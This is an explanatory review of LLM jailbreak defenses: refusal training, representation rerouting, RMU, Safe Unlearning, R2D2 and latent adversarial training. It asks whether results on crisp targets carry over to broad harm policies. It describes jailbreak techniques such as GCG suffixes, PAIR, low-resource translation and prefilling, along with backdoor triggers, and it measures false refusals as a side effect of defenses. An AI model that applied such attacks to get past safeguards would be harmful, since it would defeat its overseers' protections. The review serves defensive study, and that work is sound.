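# Do AI safety defenses tested on narrow targets also work for broad harm policies?

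## What crisp targets and broad harm policies are

Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish rules against certain uses and train the models to follow those rules. Researchers design further defenses for when users try to get around the training. Every such defense needs a target, a description of the output it should prevent, and some targets are much clearer than others.

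A ban on the word "purple" is a crisp target. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) uses this rule as a test case, counting an output as unsafe if it contains the word, capitalized or not, and safe otherwise. A few lines of code can check any text against the rule, and nobody will dispute the result. With a broad harm policy, such as a ban on "content that facilitates harm", two careful people can read the same reply and disagree about whether it breaks the rule, and either might change their mind on learning who had asked. For example, security software and ransomware both need a working encryption function. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) cites this example to explain why its test set excludes such requests.

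A crisp target is a forbidden output specified so precisely that people, or a program, can agree whether it occurred. The purple rule is an example. A broad harm policy is a set of rules that covers many kinds of harm and that nobody can apply without judging context, intent and degree. Most real targets fall between the two, and a target can cover a single subject without being crisp. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried only to stop models from helping users make bombs, but they still needed a rubric to decide what counted as a violation. A reply had to add specific technical detail well beyond Wikipedia's account, enough for a middle-schooler to build a lethal device, and at least two judges had to agree on borderline cases. Hate speech is also a single subject, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid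 measurement*, class it among the risks whose outcomes are complex or contested. A longer rubric would probably not settle the disagreement about hate speech, because people disagree about what the rubric should contain.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict text from the internet, which leaves it able to produce malware and hate speech. The developer then fine-tunes it in a shorter round of training on chosen examples. In the simplest version, the developer pairs each harmful request with a refusal and adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make the refusal more probable. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) minimize −log P(refusal | request), averaged over the harmful requests. They add a matching term for helpful answers to ordinary questions, because a model trained only on refusals may start to refuse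 harmless questions too. Developers also use preference training, which takes a better and a worse response to each request and shifts probability toward the better one.

All of this depends on a finite set of examples. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to withhold, often by putting a familiar request in a form very different from anything in the training data. Attackers have translated requests into languages with few speakers, framed them as fiction, and appended near-gibberish strings found by search algorithms. The best known of these algorithms, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), repeatedly edits the string to raise the probability that the model's reply begins the way the attacker wants.

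### Definition and enforcement

Kim and colleagues split a defense into a definition of what is forbidden and the enforcement of that definition. When a jailbreak works, either part may have failed.

Suppose there is a true set of unsafe outputs, consisting of the replies that the policy, properly understood, forbids. Usually nobody can write this set down, so a defense works with an approximate set, which may take the form of explicit rules, a trained classifier, or whatever a model learns from people's labels. The approximate set will miss some replies in the true set. An attacker who obtains one of these has beaten the defense, even if it blocks everything in the approximate set. The approximate set will also include some harmless replies, and blocking them produces false refusals, which are refusals of requests the policy permits.

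Enforcement can happen before the model, by screening or rewriting the prompt; in the model, by fine-tuning its weights; or after the model, by checking its output. Enforcement fails when the system outputs something its own definition forbids. Banning "purple" makes the true and approximate sets identical, so every failure on that task is an enforcement failure. Kim and colleagues found such failures in the fine-tuned and prompt-screening defenses they attacked.

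A definition of undesirable behavior can be precise but irrelevant to safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining it as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A milder version of this problem affects real tests. DecodingTrust, a collection of safety tests, counts an output as toxic when Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, rates it above 0.5. Kim and colleagues used the same scorer to filter the outputs of five models, replacing whatever it flagged with a refusal. Measured toxicity necessarily fell to zero for all five, because the same scorer did both the filtering and the measuring. The result shows that output filters can enforce a definition well, but not whether Perspective API's toxicity scores match what any policy forbids.

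### How attack success rate works

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, that produce the forbidden output. The rate depends on which of the two is counted. Suppose a tester tries each of 10 forbidden requests five times, and the attack succeeds twice on each of three requests and never on the other seven. The rate is 12% if the tester counts attempts (6 out of 50), but 30% if the tester counts requests with at least one success (3 out of 10).

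The second way of counting rises with persistence alone. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work out a case: at p = 0.01, 90 attempts bring the chance to about 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that ran into this. One attack had scored 89% and its rival, GCG, 31% on the same model, but the 89% allowed 392 responses per request and the 31% allowed one. (Kim and colleagues report the complement, a defense success rate. Since a defense ought to withstand every attack, they treat its rate against any one attack as an upper limit on its strength.)

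A test also needs a way to decide whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same attacks on three small models and scored them in several ways. Translation into low-resource languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, but in 4 of 150 when a language model graded whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

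Even a fairly good judge distorts comparisons if its errors are uneven. In one-shot tests the expected measured rate is

true positive rate × α + false positive rate × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. The same arithmetic applies when the harm changes and the system stays the same. A judge may recognize bomb instructions reliably and manipulative writing poorly, in which case a defense could appear to lose or keep its strength on the new harm when only the judge's accuracy has moved.

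### What the attacker knows

A success rate also depends on the attacker's capabilities and knowledge, which the US standards institute, NIST (2025), partly uses to classify attacks on AI systems. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the system, including the model's weights, and can calculate how each change to a prompt would alter the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies, as an ordinary customer does. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with intermediate access, often called grey-box access, who cannot see the weights but can read the system's hidden instructions and query the probabilities of likely next words.

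An attack may also be static or adaptive. A static attack is a fixed prompt or template written without regard to the defense being tested. Wang and colleagues gathered 321 existing bomb-related jailbreaks of this kind. An adaptive attacker designs or optimizes the attack against a particular defense. If the defense paraphrases every prompt to break up gibberish strings, the attacker looks for a prompt that still works after paraphrasing. Adaptive attacks do not require white-box access. In PAIR, a widely used method, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on the target's replies. Stopping static attacks is weak evidence that a defense is secure, because real attackers can adapt to it.

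### The benchmarks, from crisp to broad

Five standard tests supply most of the measurements in this field.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the crispest target. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had experts write four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, 3,668 of them in the conference version. Each question has one correct answer, so scoring takes no judgment. Choosing the questions did take judgment, since they stand in for hazardous knowledge without containing the most sensitive parts of it. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

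*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures false refusals, in which a model refuses a request it should answer. It has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. XSTest is near the crisp end because its safe prompts are safe by design, it contains few requests that reasonable people would argue over, and annotators agreed on how to label the responses in at least 93.8% of cases for every model.

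StrongREJECT is near the middle of the range between crisp targets and broad harm policies. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared five providers' usage policies and kept six categories that all five forbid, including violence, disinformation and hate. Their 313 prompts have answers that a person with internet access could verify. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply receives the average of its ratings for specificity and convincingness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

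HarmBench is broader, with 510 harmful behaviors in seven categories, from cybercrime to harassment. Mazeika and colleagues wrote them using a summary of four companies' policies as a guide. For most behaviors, a classifier decides whether the model carried out the behavior or clearly tried to. For copyright violations, a program checks whether the protected text appears in the output. The team removed or altered any request that many people might make for benign reasons, which took out much of what makes a broad policy hard to apply. When Kim and colleagues used the classifier as an output filter, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers on a harmless reading-comprehension test.

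*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a broad harm policy. It draws 314 risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies and covers them with 5,694 prompts. One prompt asks for a loan decision on a fictional applicant, and only a refusal gets full marks, though a bank might disagree that refusing is right. Zeng and colleagues concede that refusing everything may not be ideal. Their automated grader agreed closely with human raters (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it judges only whether a model refused or helped, because the prompt's category already determines whether the model should refuse.

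### Three meanings of transfer

A defense transfers if its measured gain persists when the forbidden content differs from what researchers built or tested the defense on. This can mean at least three things, and a defense may do well on one and badly on another.

Held-out transfer means that one trained model's gains extend to harms left out of its training. A model trained on theft would show it by also withholding bomb instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 of 200 HarmBench behaviors and tested on the other 100. How useful such a test is to a developer depends on how much the held-out requests differ from the trained ones, and two halves of one carefully filtered list may be fairly similar.

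In method transfer, a research team develops a technique on a crisp target, and a company then applies it to its whole policy, with new training data on fraud, self-harm and the other harms covered. The model doesn't have to generalize from bombs to fraud, because the company trains it on both. But the technique has to stay effective when people disagree about how to label the examples and some harmless examples closely resemble harmful ones.

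Benchmark-to-policy transfer is a question about measurement, namely whether a good score on a list of requests means that the model will comply with the policy the list represents. One obstacle is that the list may leave out much of the policy. Zeng and colleagues mapped HarmBench onto the 45 mid-level categories of their taxonomy and found that its requests fall into 12 of them. Another is that some requests may not violate the policy at all. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities from an earlier study and judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Even a list with good coverage differs from real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* criticizes AIR-Bench 2024 for testing only single exchanges and for not discussing how its scores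 translate into risk once a model is deployed.

Generalization to new attacks differs from all of these. Kim and colleagues trained a model to resist one batch of gibberish strings and tested it on a new batch, but the forbidden word was still "purple". Only the attack had changed, so even a perfect result could not have shown transfer. (Security researchers also speak of "transfer attacks", which an attacker develops on one model and uses on another, but there transfer is a property of the attack.) Experiments often change the harm and the attack together, which makes a failure hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues left jailbreak prompts out of their training data and ran the same kinds of attack on both the trained and the held-out requests, so a difference between the two results points to the change of harm.

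## How the defenses work and what each is trained to stop

Representation rerouting, RMU, Safe Unlearning, R2D2 and latent adversarial training are five ways to retrain a model on examples of what it should and should not produce. The examples define what is forbidden. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a formula that measures how far the model is from the behavior the developer wants. None of the five formulas contains anything about bombs, fraud or hate speech, so a developer can change the target by swapping the examples and keeping the formula. In principle, this makes all five easy to apply to a broad harm policy.

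Representation rerouting, RMU and latent adversarial training act on the model's internal representations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, a list of numbers that encodes the results of the processing so far. These vectors are the model's representation of the text at that layer. Later layers build on earlier ones, so changing the vectors at one layer affects the text the model produces.

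### Representation rerouting

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to recognize bad requests, so the model may still be able to answer one that a jailbreak disguises. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the answer instead. They call the general idea a "circuit breaker", and their main version of it is representation rerouting. When the model begins to produce harmful text, this method is meant to shift its internal representations away from those that would let it continue. The output then tends to break down into nonsense.

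The method needs two sets of text. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a model without safety training write short harmful requests and replies in many categories, then dropped any that closely matched the wording of a HarmBench behavior. The retain set, which holds text the model should process as before, contains ordinary conversations from the UltraChat collection and prompts from XSTest.

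Llama 3 8B, one of the two open-weight models the team retrained, already refused many harmful requests. The circuit breaker set has to evoke the representations behind harmful compliance, but including a harmful request would tend to evoke those behind refusal instead. So the team removed the harmful requests from that set and kept the replies. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the training wouldn't weaken the model's existing tendency to refuse.

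During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model under training. Call their vectors *old* and *new*. For harmful text the loss is

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(*old*, *new*)), where cos(*old*, *new*) = (*old* · *new*) / (‖*old*‖ ‖*new*‖).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For text in the retain set, the loss is the straight-line (L2) distance ‖*old* − *new*‖.

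Real representations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the original model represents a text as (3, 4).

| New vector | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss, if the text is harmful | Retain loss, if the text is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3), turned slightly | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (6, 8), doubled in length | 1 | 1 | 5 |
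| (−4, 3), at a right angle | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4), reversed | −1 | 0 | 10 |

For harmful text, the loss depends only on the vectors' direction and stops falling once they are at a right angle to their original direction. Without the ReLU, training would keep pushing them toward the exact opposite direction. For harmless text, any movement of the vectors raises the loss.

The total loss is c_s × rerouting loss + c_r × retain loss, where c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T at step t of T. For Llama, α was 10 and T was 150, so c_s fell from about 10 to 5 while c_r rose from about 0 to 5. Training therefore breaks the harmful representations first and repairs harmless behavior afterwards. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. They left the original weights unchanged and trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) in layers 0 to 20, which took 20 minutes on one GPU.

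They also checked that the mechanism worked as intended. When they gave the retrained Llama the opening of a harmful reply, the cosines changed sharply from layer 10 upward, before the model had generated any words itself. The vectors often grew much longer as well, though no part of the loss was designed to lengthen them.

### Covering outputs instead of inputs

Zou and colleagues argue from this design that defenders don't have to foresee every input that could lead to a harmful reply, and need only ensure "coverage of a well defined set of such outputs". However a jailbreak disguises a request for bomb instructions, if it works, the model writes much the same instructions and has to use representations of bomb instructions to do so. Rerouting those representations would therefore block every such jailbreak, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

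This defense relies on a harmful reply having much the same representation whatever prompt produced it. Zou and colleagues call the representation independent of the attack, but that can only be approximately true, because a language model's representation of a reply depends on all the text before it. An attacker can also change the reply itself, for instance by asking for it in code.

The claim depends equally on the words "well defined". The purple rule meets that condition exactly. For bomb-making, a developer can collect a few hundred replies and reasonably hope they resemble most others. Fraud is harder because the same polite email asking for a bank transfer can be criminal or routine depending on who sends it. Zou and colleagues included fraud, harassment and disinformation in their tests, but they limit their claims to single-turn conversations and content a model should never produce.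 When they extended the method to models that read images, they left borderline prompts out of the test. They also excluded legal and financial advice, where the harm would come from a wrong answer.

The loss itself offers little help with borderline content. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that it has no term separating harmful representations from harmless ones, since it compares each text only with its own earlier representation. They propose a triplet loss, which compares distances. For each harmful text it is

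ReLU(d(*new*, *mean*) − d(*new*, *old*) + m),

where d is a distance, *mean* is the average of the new harmful representations in the current batch of examples, and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the new vector is closer to the harmful average than to its own old position, by at least m. A matching term holds each harmless vector near its old position and away from the harmful average. Someone still has to sort the examples, though. Simko and colleagues count a prompt and reply as harmful if the content breaks the developer's rules and the reply is correct and informative, and they trained on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign samples with nothing in between.

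A small calculation shows what rerouting does when the sorting is unclear. Suppose a passage of encryption code appears in both of Zou and colleagues' sets, once in ransomware and once in a backup tool, and the original model represents it as (3, 4) both times. No new vector can bring both losses to zero. Leaving the vector unchanged gives a weighted loss of c_s × 1, while turning it to (−4, 3) gives c_r × 7.07. With the Llama settings, these are 9.5 and 3.5 at step 15, so turning the vector gives the lower loss. By step 150 they are 5 and 35, so leaving it unchanged does. The outcome depends on the coefficients and the vector's length, not on the policy. In a real model, the surrounding text would make the two vectors differ somewhat. Training could use that difference to treat the two passages differently, provided it has to do with what makes one of them a violation.

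Zou and colleagues protect borderline content mainly by including XSTest material in the retain set. This teaches the model not to refuse a request just because it contains alarming words, but it does not teach the model how to handle requests whose harmfulness is disputed. Because the model was trained on XSTest, the team could not use it as an independent measure of false refusals. They instead used 500 non-toxic requests from real ChatGPT conversations, on which Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

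A model might also satisfy the loss without becoming safer. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) warns that a model could learn to shift its harmful representations while the harmful outputs stay about as likely as before. Its method applies this loss to the tokens of the reply and adds a penalty for drifting from the original model's output probabilities.

### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) appeared a few months before representation rerouting, and Zou and colleagues built on it. Li and colleagues designed RMU to remove knowledge, reasoning that a model that no longer knows how to make a virus more dangerous cannot explain how to do it, even after a successful jailbreak.

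Before training starts, the developer draws a random vector **u**, with entries between 0 and 1, scales it to length 1 and keeps it fixed from then on. Training pushes the representation of every token of hazardous text toward a single point, c**u**, where c is a constant the developer chooses. The losses, averaged over tokens, are

forget loss = ‖*new* − c**u**‖² and retain loss = ‖*new* − *old*‖²,

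and the total is forget loss + α × retain loss. If **u** is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 6.5, the destination is (5.2, 3.9), and a hazardous token at (3, 4) contributes 2.2² + 0.1² = 4.85 to the forget loss. With c at 300 the destination is (240, 180), and the same token contributes about 87,000. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for the smallest of their three models and 300 for the other two. They set α, the weight on preserving harmless text, to between 350 and 1,600.

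RMU aims at a random point, but an earlier version steered hazardous text in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the direction hardly mattered and that the benefit came from making the vectors longer, apparently because later layers have trouble processing such large values. RMU therefore depends on vector length, which the rerouting loss ignores. When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss in their own setup, training failed to converge.

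RMU's target is defined by a set of documents. Li and colleagues used the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions for biosecurity, and passages from GitHub, filtered for relevance, for cybersecurity. They did not train on the questions. The data does not represent requests, replies or anyone's intentions, so the method suits harms that depend on specialist literature. Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. It is hard to see what documents could be used for harassment, since it takes no special knowledge.

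The retain set was Wikitext, which is general encyclopedia text. Li and colleagues had also gathered harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retained text was quite unlike the hazardous text, since training on similar text risked teaching the hazardous knowledge back. As a result, training included no examples showing where introductory virology ends and dangerous virology begins, and the models lost some introductory virology too. For dual-use knowledge, Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, which leaves the judgment about context to whoever approves the users.

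### Safe Unlearning

Zhang and colleagues later applied RMU's formula to harmful replies instead of scientific papers, which shows how easily the method's target can change. Their own method, Safe Unlearning, works on the model's output probabilities and has no term for representations.

For a harmful request x and a harmful reply y, let ρ be the probability of y under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. The unlearning term is

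−log σ(−β log ρ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

which simplifies to log(1 + ρ^β). Here β is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to changes in ρ. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 at the start, when ρ is 1. It falls to 0.095 when the reply has become ten times less likely and to 0.001 when it has become a thousand times less likely. After that there is almost nothing left to gain, so training eases off. A cruder loss that simply minimized log P(y | x) would have no floor, and could go on pushing the probability down until it damaged the rest of the model.

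The term comes from negative preference optimization, a method that keeps only the worse reply from each pair used in preference training. This teaches the model what not to write but not what to write instead, so Zhang and colleagues add the refusal and helpfulness terms from ordinary refusal training.

Ordinary preference training can sometimes also make harmful replies less likely. But its loss depends on the gap between the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful reply, and training can widen that gap by making the refusal more likely without making the harmful reply much less likely. Zhang and colleagues found that direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, sharply reduced the probability of harmful replies when its β parameter was small, but reduced it much less when β was large.

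GPT-4o wrote the refusals for Safe Unlearning's 100 training requests, and a Llama model without safety training wrote the harmful replies. The team checked the results by hand and mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations. Safe Unlearning uses the term "harmful knowledge" loosely, to cover both a racist joke and the steps for making a bomb, so the method can apply to harms that have no technical literature. But someone must still supply specific replies that count as harmful.

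When the requests came from HarmBench's filtered list, the training data had no examples near the line between harmful and harmless. False refusals on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 4.0% to 29.6% for a Llama model and from 2.8% to 7.2% for a Mistral model. Both models still gave useful answers to at least 97 of 100 harmless questions on related topics, such as how cash machines work. But those questions were obviously harmless, unlike XSTest's safe prompts, which are worded to look dangerous.

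### R2D2 and training on attack prompts

In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that defeat the current model, trains the model to resist them, and repeats the search on the updated model. The search is the slow step for language models. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model using GCG, the algorithm that edits near-gibberish strings.

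Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense or R2D2, saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts and improving them little by little. Each prompt comes with a target string that the attack tries to make the model produce. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the model as it currently stands, to make the target string more likely.
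3. Update the model's weights to make the target string less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool so that the prompts stay varied.

The update in step 3 combines an "away" loss, −log(1 − P(target | prompt)), with a "toward" loss, −log P(refusal | prompt). The away loss is 2.3 if the attack has raised the target's probability to 0.9, and 0.11 once training has lowered it to 0.1. A third term trains the model on UltraChat conversations to keep it useful. The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Building all 4,000 attack prompts from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

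R2D2 needs less harmful text than representation rerouting does, because a target string can be much shorter than a full reply. Short targets could help with a broad policy, since compliant replies to very different requests, such as for a phishing email and a bomb recipe, may begin in similar ways. They could also be a weakness, because the away loss doesn't train the model against harmful replies that begin differently. R2D2 improved resistance to every attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried, but it helped less against attacks such as PAIR that are unlike GCG, the attack used in training. They suggest training on several kinds of attack at once.

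R2D2 balances the attacks only with ordinary conversations, so the model isn't trained on borderline content. The R2D2 model refused 10.6% of the ChatGPT requests that Zou and colleagues used to measure false refusals, compared with 2.0% for a standard Mistral model of the same size.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training trains a model against a simulated attacker that alters the model's internal activations instead of the prompt. This is faster than searching for attack prompts because activations can be adjusted gradually, while text can only change by whole tokens. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) develops a targeted version, in which the attacker tries to produce a particular harmful reply.

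A model can be split at some layer into a lower part f and an upper part g, so that its output for a prompt x is g(f(x)). The attacker adds a change δ, of length at most ε, to the activations f(x), which makes the output g(f(x) + δ). Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal.

The inner step holds the weights fixed and looks for the δ that minimizes

−log P(harmful reply) − log(1 − P(refusal)),

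with both probabilities computed under the altered activations. The search moves δ a little in the direction that lowers this loss, and shrinks it back to length ε whenever it grows too long. If ε is 1 and a step produces δ = (1.2, −1.6), which has length 2, the search halves it to (0.6, −0.8). Starting from activations of (3, 4), the attacker can then reach (3.6, 3.2).

The outer step keeps that δ in place and adjusts the weights to minimize the same expression with the replies swapped:

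−log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful reply)).

The model learns to refuse even when something has pushed its activations toward compliance. A further loss term, computed without any attack, preserves its behavior on ordinary conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once, each with its own limit. They altered only the activations for the prompt, because the attack is optimized for a compliant reply while the model is trained to refuse.

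A jailbreak prompt also works by changing the activations, so training against many values of δ may protect against prompts that nobody has written yet. Some values of δ will match no text that anyone could type, and training against those is wasted effort. But the method takes relatively little computation. The jailbreak defense that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, which also attacked the model's input vectors, needed about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 needed more than 6,500 times as much.

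Earlier, untargeted versions of latent adversarial training only pushed the model away from the desired reply, so they didn't need examples of the forbidden output. Having those examples helped against at least some attacks, although doing without them would seem convenient for a policy whose violations are hard to describe. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the targeted and untargeted versions on Llama 3, the untargeted version did much worse against GCG and against prefilling, an attack that supplies the first words of a harmful reply. The gap was small against most other attacks.

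Another experiment suggests that the training examples don't have to match the eventual failure exactly. The team trained models containing backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on harmful behavior, without knowing the triggers or seeing the replies they produced. They used a general collection of harmful and harmless replies instead. Adding targeted latent attacks to preference training made it far better at removing the backdoors. The experiment doesn't show that the labels can be vague, because the collection still marked one reply in each pair as better.

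Latent attacks can also strengthen other defenses. When they were combined with RMU, the attacker altered the activations just before RMU's layer to help the model recall hazardous text, and the model was trained to map the altered representation to c**u** anyway. Simko and colleagues use a related idea to find harder examples for their triplet loss. They insert a small attacking network at a random layer to produce harmful representations that closely resemble harmless ones. These examples come from replies already labeled harmful, so they don't help with replies whose harmfulness people dispute.

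Sheshadri and colleagues tested their models on harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. Compliance fell slightly, from 97.6% to 96.2% for Llama 2 and from 100% to 99.8% for Llama 3.

### What the developer must decide in advance

All five methods need someone to sort the examples before training, and none has a term for an example whose label depends on context. In the table, "broad" means the first tests covered many kinds of harm, even where their makers had removed most of the ambiguous requests.

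| Method | What the developer must specify | First tests | Content near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | Harmful replies, text to preserve, and the layers to act on | Broad: HarmBench | Trains on XSTest prompts as text to preserve; has no term separating harmful from harmless |
| RMU | Documents on the hazardous subject, unrelated text to preserve, a layer, and the constant c | Narrow: WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity | No nearby harmless text in training; some neighboring knowledge disappears too |
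| Safe Unlearning | Harmful requests, each with a harmful reply and a refusal, plus ordinary conversations | Broad: HarmBench, including requests left out of training | No borderline examples in training; false refusals rise, steeply on one model |
| R2D2 | An attack method, target strings, and a fixed refusal, plus ordinary conversations | Broad: HarmBench | No borderline examples in training; more refusals of harmless requests |
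| Targeted latent adversarial training | Harmful requests, each with a harmful reply and a refusal, plus layers and a limit on the attack | Both: jailbreaks and backdoors, and unlearning of WMDP subjects and Harry Potter | Tests on harmless look-alikes but does not train on them; compliance falls slightly |

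## Arguments for and against expecting transfer

A developer who applies any of these methods to a broad harm policy must deal with an imperfect definition as well as imperfect enforcement. This is an argument against expecting transfer, because a method that cannot enforce a perfect definition should do no better with an imperfect one.

After attacking defenses of the purple rule, Kim and colleagues doubt that the approaches they broke would work for complicated definitions learned from data. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to research on attacking and defending language models in general. They write that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully scoped, formal problems, there is "little hope" for the fuzzier ones.

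### When failure on an easy target counts

A defense's failure on an easy target is stronger evidence that it will fail on a broad harm policy if the policy covers that target. A defense that cannot withhold bomb instructions has failed to enforce a policy that prohibits them, however well it handles fraud. No harm policy covers the word "purple", so failing to suppress it suggests failure on harmful content only if harmful content is at least as hard to suppress, and there are reasons to doubt that.

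A target that is easy to state can still be hard to enforce. The word "purple" appears in harmless text about grapes, bruises and sunsets, so training has to suppress the word without damaging what the model knows about those subjects. Harmful replies may share internal features that a method can act on, while sentences containing "purple" may have little in common except the word.

A single slip also breaks the purple rule, but useful bomb instructions run to many sentences, and a method that disrupts the model's representations could derail the reply at any of them. If the disruption has an independent 10% chance of working in each sentence, a one-sentence reply gets through 90% of the time and a 20-sentence reply only 12% of the time.

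Rando and colleagues discuss a related argument that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than earlier attacks on image classifiers. A classifier that mislabels a cat as guacamole can't be fixed by banning the label, because it must still label real guacamole correctly. A language model never needs to explain how to build explosives, so those explanations could be banned in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, which makes such a ban hard to define and test. The argument also gets weaker as the policy gets broader. A ban on fraud can't block every email asking for payment, because many are legitimate.

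### Why success on an easy target proves less

A program that searches every reply for "purple" perfectly enforces a rule against using the word. Nobody can write such an exact program for hate speech, so this perfect score is very little evidence of how well output filtering would enforce a hate speech policy. This is why Kim and colleagues first published their paper under the title *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*. They argue that output filtering already works when forbidden output is well defined, though it slows the system down, and that no enforcement method can succeed without a good definition.

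A small calculation shows how far a benchmark score can be from protection under the whole policy. Let c be the share of forbidden attempts that the written definition covers, e the attack success rate inside the definition, and g the success rate outside it. Then

success rate under the whole policy = c × e + (1 − c) × g.

Suppose the definition covers 80% of what the policy forbids, and enforcement stops 99% of attempts inside the definition and none outside it. If 1,000 attempts are spread evenly across the policy, 8 of the 800 inside the definition succeed, as do all 200 outside it. The true success rate is 20.8%, but a benchmark built from the same definition shows 1%.

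| Situation | Benchmark shows | Rate under the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: c = 0.8, e = 0.01, g = 1 | 1% | 20.8% |
| Ten times fewer enforcement failures: e = 0.001 | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Wider definition: c = 0.9 | 1% | 10.9% |
| Defense also stops half of the attempts outside the definition: g = 0.5 | 1% | 10.8% |

The only change that improves the benchmark score barely affects the true rate. Either of the other two changes roughly halves the true rate, and the benchmark doesn't register it. (Widening the definition may also bring in more harmless replies, which the calculation ignores.)

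In the first three rows, an attacker who knows where the gap is can aim at it and succeed every time. At the starting point, even one who picks targets at random has a 69% chance of getting through at least once in five independent tries, compared with 5% if every try falls inside the definition. Rando and colleagues similarly distinguish average-case from worst-case security. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved.

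A test on "purple" fixes c at 1, so it can measure e but not g. The value of e could also change with the target, since people label examples of a broad policy less consistently. Much of the disagreement about held-out transfer concerns g, because training on examples might teach a model to withhold things the examples never mentioned. Kim and colleagues accept that an imperfect specification might cover gaps in this way, but think it unlikely to do so reliably.

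Research on image classification is the obvious precedent for starting with an easy target. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), an influential early paper studied tiny changes to images as a toy problem because it was easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would generalize. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the problem the field's "drosophila", after the fruit fly used in genetics, and warns that it is not a model of real-world security. An attacker who can change an image freely can also make tiny changes, so a defense against that attacker must resist tiny changes, but resisting them is not enough. Rando and colleagues say the toy problem remains largely unsolved, so the precedent gives a reason to expect slow progress but can't show whether a solution would have generalized.

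### The case for transfer

The main argument for transfer is that harmful replies resemble one another even when the requests do not. When Zhang and colleagues plotted a Llama model's internal representations, replies to harmful requests clustered apart from replies to harmless ones. Training that changes part of a cluster may change the rest too. But the harmless replies in the plot answered harmless questions, so the clusters may partly reflect subject matter.

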